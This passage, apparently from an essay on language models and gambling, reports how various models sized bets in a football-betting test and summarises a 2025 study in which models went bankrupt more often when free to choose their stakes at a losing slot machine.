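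Nearly all the models discussed the Kelly criterion, but many did not use it. In nine runs the model had no principled way of sizing its bets, and in seven it wrote code for the Kelly formula but never called it when placing bets. Kimi K2.5 correctly wrote a function for staking a quarter of the Kelly fraction, which can never be more than 25% of the bankroll. After repeated formatting errors kept it from using the function, it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

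In a few runs, the models bet more carefully. In one, GPT-5.4 concluded from its results that it could not beat the bookmakers and bet pennies for the rest of the season. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses. These two models never went broke, and they lost money mainly because their forecasts were worse than the bookmakers'.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six older or smaller models a much simpler problem. Each model started with $100 at a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. Each bet therefore lost 10% of the stake on average, so the best decision was to stop at once. When every bet was fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games, depending on the model. When they could choose any bet from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt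 in about 5% to 72% of games.

Larger bets explain some of this, so Lee and colleagues also tested three of the models with the same maximum bet in both groups. The models had to bet the maximum every time in one group and could bet any amount up to it in the other. Averaged over the three models, bankruptcy was still 7 to 45 percentage points more common when they could choose the amount. They usually bet much less than the maximum in that group but played for longer.

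Another test, with the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B, separated the choice of a stake from the chance to change it. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the experimenters set a stake of $70, in 5% when it chose one stake and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again after every round. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger lies in choosing a new stake after a loss. But some of the gap may arise simply because a player who has lost $70 out of $100 can't afford another $70 bet, while one who can change her stake can go on to lose the other $30.

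The models' goals also affected how often they went bankrupt. In a second game, where every investment lost money on average, Lee and colleagues told some models to set their own target. These models went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with 19% without this instruction, and often raised their targets as they played. Telling a model to maximise its final balance did not have this effect.

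Maximising growth and maximising expected value both mean not playing these games, so the games do not favour growth over expected value as an objective. In the slot-machine game, models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their stakes freely, but explicitly telling them to maximise expected value reduced this increase. Ruin was also easy to foresee, since a model could check its balance and stop.
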